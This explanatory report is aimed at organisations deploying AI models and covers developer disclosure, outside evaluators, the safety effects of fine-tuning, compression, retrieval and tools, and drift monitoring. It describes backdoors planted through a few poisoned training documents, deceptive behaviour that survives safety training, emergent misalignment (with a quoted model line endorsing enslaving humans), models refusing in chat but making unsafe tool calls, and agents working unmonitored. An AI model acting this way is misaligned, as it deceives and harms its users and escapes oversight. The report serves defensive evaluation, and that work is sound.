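Fear of lawsuits would be a natural motive for withholding information, though a company is unlikely to announce it. A published failure rate is evidence that the developer knew about the failure, but also that it warned its customers, so silence isn't obviously safer. Internal documents can come out in court anyway. Anthropic has published some embarrassing material. The topics that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* takes from the August report include a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case of agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The legal argument for withholding is strongest for advice from the company's lawyers, which a deployer doesn't need.

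Some information is probably missing only because nobody has got round to publishing it. Another company turned down the transparency index because its team was too busy. After Wan and colleagues sent the 13 companies their provisional scores, the companies spent a few weeks in emails and meetings clarifying, correcting or adding to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. The average score rose by almost ten points, though some of that increase came from clearing up misunderstandings.

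### Confidential disclosure, outside evaluators and attestations

A developer that won't publish its test documents can still show them to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. Epic did something similar but less formal when it told researchers its accuracy range for the second sepsis model. With the full counts, a deployer can do the recalculation itself. The hospital in the example at the start of this section would need only one number, and the calculation would take about a minute.

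But confidentiality has drawbacks for everyone else. Two hospitals bound by confidentiality agreements can't compare what the vendor told them, and a broadly worded agreement might stop one of them from publishing a study like Michigan's. The developer also chooses which documents to show. A large bank can make disclosure a condition of the sale and write audit rights into the contract, but a dental practice buying a chatbot can't.

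An outside evaluator is more useful to small customers because it can publish its conclusions for all of them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian article that the six researchers have company laptops and internal tools, and that Anthropic has given up the right to veto what they publish. Anthropic can still demand redactions in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower than in the November assessment, which METR had begun in August and in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

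The right to comment on redactions is useful because it lets evaluators tell readers whether they think the published evidence is enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, though readers can't check this. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) also says that the depth of access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

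Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR isn't independent, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is hard to answer as long as the arrangement is voluntary. In favour of METR's independence, it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

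Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra concedes that METR itself fell short of this when it investigated a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

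For most deployers, the larger limitation is that METR's reviews look for catastrophic risks. An insurer can't work out its rate of wrong advice from a finding that the model probably won't cause a catastrophe. The reviews can also be out of date when published. Jurkovic and colleagues described models as they stood in July but published in October, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. An evaluator with similar access could check ordinary figures, such as error rates by language, if a developer or a group of customers asked. Outsiders can also test a model without an invitation, but they may be breaking the developer's terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore supports safe harbours, which protect good-faith evaluators from legal action.

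An attestation takes less work than either. The developer puts its name to a statement that specific facts are true. OpenAI did this for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 by answering the questions on an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that their measurements weren't misleading.

An attestation lets a deployer hold the developer responsible if the statement turns out to be false, though it doesn't let the deployer verify anything. It works best for facts that the developer knows and an outsider can't discover. An insurer could ask its supplier to confirm that the model on sale has the same weights and quantization as the one in the published tests, that none of the test questions were in the training data, and that the supplier has reported every run of the test, not only the best one. The supplier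 can answer yes or no to each of these without revealing how it trained the model. "The model is safe for insurance claims" would be a poor attestation, because it is a judgement about a use that the supplier may know little about.

A firm that downloads a model's weights for free often has no contract with the developer and may have nobody to ask. But because it has the weights, it can run the missing tests itself.

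## What a deployer inherits from a pre-trained model, and what adaptation changes

A firm that has a model's weights can repeat the developer's tests, but it needs results for the version it will run, which is seldom the version it downloaded. Suppose the insurer stops paying for an interface and downloads an open model for its claims assistant. After the developer has run its tests, the insurer trains the model further on past claims, compresses it to fit a cheaper server, writes a system prompt, and connects the assistant to its policy documents and payment system.

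Further training and compression change the model's weights. Adding a system prompt, documents or a payment system doesn't change the weights, but it changes what the model reads or what its output can do. The developer's description of the original training data remains accurate after all these changes, but the share of harmful requests that the model complies with can rise to more than 50 times the developer's figure.

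### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, in which each example pairs a request with the answer the deployer wants. The training software calculates how probable the model makes that answer and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. If θ stands for the weights the developer released, fine-tuning looks for a change Δ that minimises

loss = −Σ log P(answer | system prompt, request; θ + Δ)

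where the sum runs over the deployer's examples. The insurer's claims contain no requests for help with a robbery, so nothing in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. If a change that improves the claims answers also weakens refusals, the training won't correct it.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many deployers use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights (about 16.8 million), the addition commonly has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent as many. Training an addition this small can still undo a good deal of the model's safety training.

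Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Fraud and malware were among the categories where safety consistently declined most, so an insurer that looked only at the average could underestimate the risk it cares about.

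Both models are obsolete, but much newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives that share for four of the models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples.

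| Model | Before | After general instructions or coding tasks | After maths problems or medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

Training that changed all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance to between 53 and 84 percent. After LoRA training on Alpaca, the same model gave a numbered plan when asked how to rob a bank, but when trained on maths problems instead, it still refused.

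An insurer that trains its assistant to write helpful replies to customers is probably closer to the third column, and one that only trains it to sort claims into categories may be closer to the fourth. But the type of data isn't a reliable guide. The maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, and the results differed by 5 points in the median case and by up to 26. The insurer therefore has to test the version it will use, because a good result from last month's training run doesn't guarantee one from this month's. Stopping training early doesn't help much, because in the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after about 200 examples.

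A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it distinguishes them and answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer begins, the internal states for the two kinds of request had moved closer together, especially in the versions that complied most. At that point, the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

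The distinction remains after fine-tuning, even when the model no longer refuses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites an explanation from earlier research that fits this result: safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A deployer with the weights might be able to use such a probe as a filter, though it worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources.

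Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had a lower rate of safety violations, and the average difference of 3.4 points was not statistically significant. With only 14 pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse, so a hospital can't infer much about a model's safety from the label "medical".

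Deployers can also add examples of refusals to their own data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the worst answers fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 percent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. More deliberate training can work better, as in an August 2026 Anthropic study where AI agents designed further training against faults such as deception and flattery. The best methods improved safety scores without reducing the model's abilities.

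After fine-tuning, the developer's refusal rates no longer apply. Its finding that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge probably still holds if the new data doesn't supply that knowledge. But if the developer reported only that the model didn't help with weapons, the model may have had the knowledge and refused to share it, and fine-tuning can remove that refusal. A deployer may not know that a model has been fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations can take fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training, so the insurer may start from a model whose safety training someone else has already weakened.

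### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to its training data. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Kwon's *Emergent Misalignment* quotes one answer from a fine-tuned model: "Humans should be enslaved by AI." *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under other conditions, including in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results instead of supplying example answers).

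In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, describes control experiments suggesting that the model learns more than bad coding. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on the same kind of insecure code caused almost none when the requests asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The misalignment therefore seems to come from training on examples of an assistant slipping flaws into the work of someone who didn't ask for them.

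Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer an explanation for why the change spreads beyond the trained task. A model can fit bad examples of a task by becoming worse in general or only on that task. They found that the general change fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances of the weights. They could produce the narrow change only by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

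Evans also reports that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. A deployer that only repeated the developer's refusal tests could therefore approve a model that volunteers malicious advice. The deployer should also ask ordinary open-ended questions, including some unrelated to its business, and compare the answers with the original model's.

Few insurers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. Some might train one on years of their own software, including its security holes, but scattered mistakes would expose the model to far less flawed code than a dataset made up entirely of it. Less obvious data may carry some risk, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites research in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough to cause misalignment. Further training on harmless data may not fully repair the model. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning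 Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it lowered an answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55. The first answer had described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, and the second was judgemental and stereotyped.

### Compression

Quantization is the usual way to compress a model. At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to one of 16 values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The developer has usually tested the full-size model, but a third party often makes the compressed copy.

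People who compress a model tend to check that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough to show that the model is still safe, using 51 versions of six small models. In ten versions, text quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the ten versions were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, though only 11 of the 51 versions used these methods. Milder compression, to 5 bits or more, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

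Compression can also increase refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 percent of 400 prompts designed to get round its safety training, and the 4-bit copy complied with 35 percent. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change is not clearly an improvement. In a different test, which supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to harmful content more often than the original did, in 24 percent of cases compared with 18 percent.

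Kaya then altered the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. On average this hardly changed either model's refusals, so the shifts came from the particular rounding errors. A different 4-bit format shifted neither model's refusals. A deployer therefore can't predict the effect on refusals from the number of bits, although 8-bit copies showed no measurable shift in any of the three models.

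A model's refusal rate can stay almost the same while the requests it refuses change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports on compressing a model's working memory instead of its weights. Its percentages work out to Mistral-7B refusing 114 of 320 harmful requests before compression and 107 at 4 bits. But the compressed model answered 23 requests it had previously refused and refused 16 it had previously answered. An insurer that checked only the total would miss this change, even if all 23 requests were about insurance fraud.

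A deployer can test whether compression changed a model's refusals by sending the same prompts to the original and the compressed copy and counting those that only one of them complies with. In Kaya's test of Llama, the original alone complied with 54 prompts and the copy alone with 13. If compression made no difference, these 67 cases would split about evenly. A deployer with both files can run this comparison in an afternoon. Until it does, it should treat the developer's refusal rate as a measurement of a different model.

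### Instructions, documents and tools

A system prompt can substantially change a model's refusal rate without changing its weights, as Anthropic's did for Claude Fable 5.1. The rates the developer measured without a system prompt give the insurer a baseline. Once the insurer has written its own instructions, it has to measure the rates again, and repeat this after each substantial rewrite.

Connecting the assistant to the policy documents means adding retrieval. For each question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and puts them into the prompt. This tends to make answers more accurate. However, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make models less safe, even when both the model and the documents were safe on their own.

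Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by asking five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and varying which articles came with each question. Without any articles, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6 percent of the time. With the article that contained the answer, its rate rose to 41 percent, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 16 to 83 percent. Articles on the same topic without the answer had little effect on Llama. Unrelated articles lowered its rate to 0.3 percent, probably because it couldn't find the answer in them rather than because it became more cautious.

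The increase is partly because the models could now copy information they had lacked. But they could also have refused, and the developer's tests didn't show which ones would. On a separate measure of unsafe answers, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer. For an insurer, the danger is more likely to come from its own fraud manual than from information about explosives. If the manual is in the document store, the model might give useful instructions to a customer who asks how people stage a car crash.

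Tools such as the payment system change more, because the model can now act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law to five models, first as ordinary chat and then with tools such as one for wire transfers. They measured

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

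The result ranged from 10 percent for Command R to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B, which had one of the highest refusal rates in chat. Command R used a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure isn't evidence of good judgement.

Gupta and colleagues reworded the requests to mention the tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But other studies found similar effects. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts and found no violations in chat but violation rates of up to 85 percent with tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports weaker refusals in models that use tools to examine images, and suggests that the original request gets lost among the tools' results. Repeating the request and the image before the final answer helped somewhat,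 and an insurer that handles photographs could easily try this.

Anthropic has given a plausible reason for the gap in its own models. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training data was chats without tools, which turned out not to be enough to align a model that uses them.

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma-3-27B and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral-7B. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised Mistral-7B's divergence to 49 percent. A developer's measurements of the model's knowledge or image reading should still be useful after the insurer connects a tool, but the model's refusal rate in chat is very weak evidence of which payments the assistant will make.

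### Defects that come with the model

Some faults were in the model before the deployer touched it, and fine-tuning for a narrow task won't reliably remove them.

A language model learns the associations in its training text, including prejudices about names, places and occupations. The insurer usually can't inspect that text, but it can test for the effects. It could run 1,000 old claims through the assistant twice, changing only the claimant's name. If 40 claims succeed only under the first name and 12 only under the second, the name is affecting decisions, because a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. The insurer should run this test before and after fine-tuning, since the past decisions used to fine-tune the model may reflect the prejudices of the insurer's own staff.

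Models also memorise some of their training data and can repeat it word for word, especially passages that occurred many times. This can include personal details or copyrighted text, which the deployer would then be showing to the public. Fine-tuning adds the deployer's own records to what the model may repeat. An assistant trained on real claims could reveal one customer's injury to another, even with no access to the claims database. The insurer can reduce this risk by removing names and other identifying details before training.

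A third party may also have deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to find with ordinary tests. In one such test, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues had tampered with gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 percent of harmful instructions, compared with 1.8 percent for the original. When the instructions contained the trigger, the rate was 63.3 percent. Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that deceptive behaviour it had planted in its own models survived its best efforts to train it away.

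An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by getting documents into its training data, without access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed stays about the same as models and their training data grow. As few as 250 were enough, even when they made up only 0.00016 percent of the data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. A deployer therefore can't assume that a huge dataset makes a few bad documents harmless. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the biggest commercial models.

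Checking the fine-tuning data is worthwhile but can miss harmful data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a deployer adds clean data of a similar kind. An insurer could test a purchased dataset, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by training a model on that dataset combined with its own records. The experiments mixed both kinds of data in one training run, so they don't show that clean fine-tuning would strengthen a backdoor already present in a downloaded model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

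NIST (2026) is working on common terms for such attacks and the defences against them. Its draft taxonomy is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

### Checking where a model came from

Because testing can't rule out a planted behaviour, a deployer also needs to know who made its model and whether anyone has altered it. Several checks help, but each establishes something quite narrow.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
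|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to the one the hash came from | Who made that file |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key released this exact file | Whether the model is sound, or someone stole the key |
| Format that can't run code | Opening the weights file won't start a hidden program | How the model behaves, and what any accompanying code does |
| Lineage record | Which models and changes the publisher says it descends from | Whether the record is true and complete |
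| AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the developer publishes the code, the insurer can calculate the code for its own copy and compare the two. But someone who has broken into the download page may be able to replace both the file and the code beside it, so the code should come from a separate source.

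A signature deals with that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The insurer still has to make sure that the public key belongs to the developer. A valid signature shows who released the file, but if poisoned documents got into the training data unnoticed, the developer will sign the backdoored model in good faith and the signature will still be valid.

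Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run as soon as someone opens the file. A malicious file could therefore attack the insurer's server before anyone used the model. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their labels. However, some models come with separate programs that the user has to run, and a safe weights format doesn't protect against malicious code in those programs.

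Lineage records list a model's ancestors and what people did at each step. Hugging Face shows them as a "model tree", based largely on what uploaders declare. A deployer that has the weights of both parent and child can check part of the record. If someone claims to have used LoRA on certain parts of a model, the other parts should match the parent's exactly, unless someone has since compressed the file. Lineage also matters when a model is trained on data that another model generated. Anthropic's research index describes how such data can pass on the generating model's traits through hidden signals, and Clarke and colleagues note that this requires both models to have the same starting point. A firm that knows the ancestry of both models can avoid training one on the other's data if they share that starting point.

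A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version adds items such as the base model, the datasets and the fine-tuning. If a backdoor were found in a popular open model, the insurer could use these lists and its own inventory of models to find every product built on that model. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces an interview with Allan Friedman, a pioneer of these lists, on why knowing what software contains is only a first step.

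A list of components doesn't describe their faults. In the playbook to its risk framework, NIST recommends that organisations document the risks they have left untreated and tell those who acquire the system about its known limitations. An insurer with both the component list and this record of risks would know what it had bought and what the supplier had not fixed.

Once the insurer fine-tunes or compresses the model, the file no longer matches the developer's hash and signature. The insurer should calculate a new hash for the finished version and keep it with the test results to show which file was tested. If the insurer used the model through a paid interface instead, it would have no file to hash.

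## Detecting that a model has changed or is failing

A customer who uses a model through a paid interface has no file to hash, so they can detect a change in the model only from its answers. A deployer who has the file can check that the weights are unchanged, but the model may still give more wrong answers than it did a year ago, because the cases it handles or the correct answers have changed.

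### Three causes of a rise in failures

Suppose the insurer finds that its claims assistant now gets 4 percent of answers wrong, up from 2 percent. The overall rate is an average across the types of claim:

failure rate = Σ (share of claims of type *i*) × (failure rate on type *i*)

The supplier may have changed the model, so that the same question gets a different answer. The inputs may have changed. For instance, the insurer may now sell more travel policies, so the assistant gets more questions about them, which it always answered less well. Or the link between inputs and outcomes may have changed. If the insurer stops covering flooded basements in January and nobody updates the assistant's documents, it will keep giving the old answer, which is now wrong. Predictive models have the same problem. In a recession, for example, borrowers with a given credit score default more often than they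 used to.

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its risk framework, uses "drift" for any change over time in a deployed system's performance and trustworthiness. Statisticians usually call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs "concept drift". The overall failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, but other measurements do.

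| What changed | Answers to fixed test questions | Mix of live cases | Live failures within each type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Change | Stays the same | Rise, if the new model is worse |
| The deployer's inputs | Stay the same | Changes | Stay about the same |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | Stay the same | Stays the same | Rise |

The insurer can also cause the pattern in the top row by rewriting its system prompt or reorganising its documents. To check for this, it can send some test questions straight to the interface with a fixed prompt. If those answers stay the same while the full product's answers change, the cause is probably on the insurer's side.

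The case in the bottom row is the easiest to miss. The assistant gives the same answers to the test questions as before, so its score stays the same until somebody notices that the answer key is also out of date.

### The monitoring loop

A deployer needs several kinds of check, because each one misses something that another can catch.

1. **Pin a version.** The insurer should request a named release, not whatever the supplier currently calls the latest, and record the name with every answer. It should also record its own prompt, settings and document versions.
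2. **Keep a private test set.** Past claims work well if claims staff have agreed on the right answers. The set should include cases that went wrong before.
3. **Run it on a schedule and before every update.** It is worth running the set twice on the first day, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A notice such as OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which gave no cause when the company posted it on 27 October, is a good reason for an extra run.
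4. **Have people review a random sample of live answers.** The test set can't contain a question that customers only started asking last week.
5. **Compare answers with outcomes when they arrive.** For the insurer, these include appeals and decisions that a court or ombudsman reverses.
6. **Trigger a response chosen in advance.** One alarm might mean that staff confirm every payment, and a confirmed doubling of errors might mean going back to the previous version.

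NIST lists the general responses as avoiding, accepting, mitigating or transferring a risk, but it sets no thresholds for choosing between them. The insurer has to set its own, and it should do so before the first alarm, when nobody has a reason to argue that this particular one doesn't count. (It also has to settle who may switch the assistant off.)

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Lenders have long used the population stability index to check whether this month's applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a score. It sorts cases into categories and compares the expected share *e* of each category with its actual share *a*:

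PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

Every term is zero or positive, so an increase in one category can't cancel out a decrease in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. Here is the index for the insurer's claims after a storm and in the holiday season.

| Type of claim | Usual share | After a storm | Contribution | Holiday season | Contribution |
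|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 50% | 30% | 0.102 | 40% | 0.022 |
| Home | 30% | 55% | 0.152 | 30% | 0 |
| Travel | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 30% | 0.041 |
| Index | | | 0.27 | | 0.06 |

The index measures how much the mix of claims has changed, which is a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Suppose the assistant gets 1 percent of motor claims wrong, 2 percent of home claims and 5 percent of travel claims. With the usual mix, its overall failure rate is 2.1 percent. After the storm, the rate is 2.15 percent, so the "large" change hardly matters. In the holiday season, the rate rises to 2.5 percent, although the index is well below 0.1.

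The index also depends on which categories are used. It would stay at zero if the share of motor claims held steady while half the photographs in those claims became fakes. Small samples inflate the index, which averages about 0.09 with ten categories and 100 new cases even when nothing has changed.

### How many cases a test needs

To plan a test, the insurer has to choose the smallest rise it wants to detect, the significance level (the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed) and the power (the chance of an alarm when the rise is real). To compare a round of tests at failure rate *p*₁ with a later one at *p*₂, it needs about this many cases in each round:

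*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from 80 percent power. Detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about 1,140 cases per round, and detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,800.

Using the same questions each time can reduce the number needed to detect a change. Suppose the insurer tests 500 claims in each of two rounds, and failures rise from 10 to 20. If the rounds used different claims, the rise would just miss significance at the 5 percent level. If they used the same claims, the insurer can count only those whose result changed, as it does when comparing a compressed model with the original. If 13 claims newly fail and 3 newly succeed, the rise is probably real.

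Frequent testing creates a different problem, which is false alarms. At the 5 percent level, a daily test gives about 18 a year, and staff who have investigated a dozen will probably ignore the next one. The insurer could require much stronger evidence each day to limit false alarms to one every 20 years, but then it would need about 3,100 cases a day to keep the same power.

A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence from one day to the next. One of the simplest is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To watch for a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the insurer keeps a running total. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, and each right answer subtracts ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.0206. If the total would fall below zero, the insurer resets it to zero.

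While the failure rate is 2 percent, 100 answers lower the total by about 0.6 on average, so it stays near zero. At 4 percent, 100 answers raise it by about 0.8. If the insurer grades 100 answers a day and sets the alarm to go off at a total of 5.2, it should get about one false alarm a year and detect a doubling of the failure rate after about 560 answers, or just under six days. Eight wrong answers in quick succession would also set off the alarm. These figures assume that the usual failure rate is 2 percent. If it is actually 2.5 percent, false alarms will be much more frequent.

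Some failures are so rare that the insurer hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does. Grading 30,000 answers at 100 a day takes ten months, and the model may well have changed by then.

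### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

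The original test asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe repeating the test with 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the model's default guess had reversed and neither version was good at the task. They distinguish a model's capability, which developers build in expensive training that they don't repeat, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning changes regularly, and they saw evidence of a change only in behaviour.

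Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. This result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's partly because the two groups tested different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor such as 2 or 5, which the March version often found. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

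The coding results are more useful to a deployer. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was right. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share of working programs had risen from 52 to 70 percent. A firm whose software ran the code directly would have had a broken product in June, even though the model's code had improved.

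Many of a model's answers can also change even when its score changes little. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, some becoming right and others wrong. A deployer should track the number of changed answers as well as the net score, and compare that number with the variation between runs of the same version. Between March and June, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, compared with 3 to 7 percent when the same version was run twice.

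OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate names, so the study shows how an upgrade can affect a product. It isn't evidence that the company altered a pinned version. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, so pinning a version just delayed the upgrade.

### Testing whether an interface serves the stated model

Many companies sell access to the same open models. A seller can cut its costs by compressing the model or by answering some requests with a smaller one, and a buyer who sees only the model's responses may not notice.

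Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question about two samples. The tester sends 25 prompts about ten times each to the interface and to a copy of the model that it trusts. It then measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or character:

distance = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B

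If samples A and B come from the same model, an answer from A resembles one from B as much as it resembles another from A, and the distance between the samples is close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77 percent against changes such as compression and hidden watermarks.

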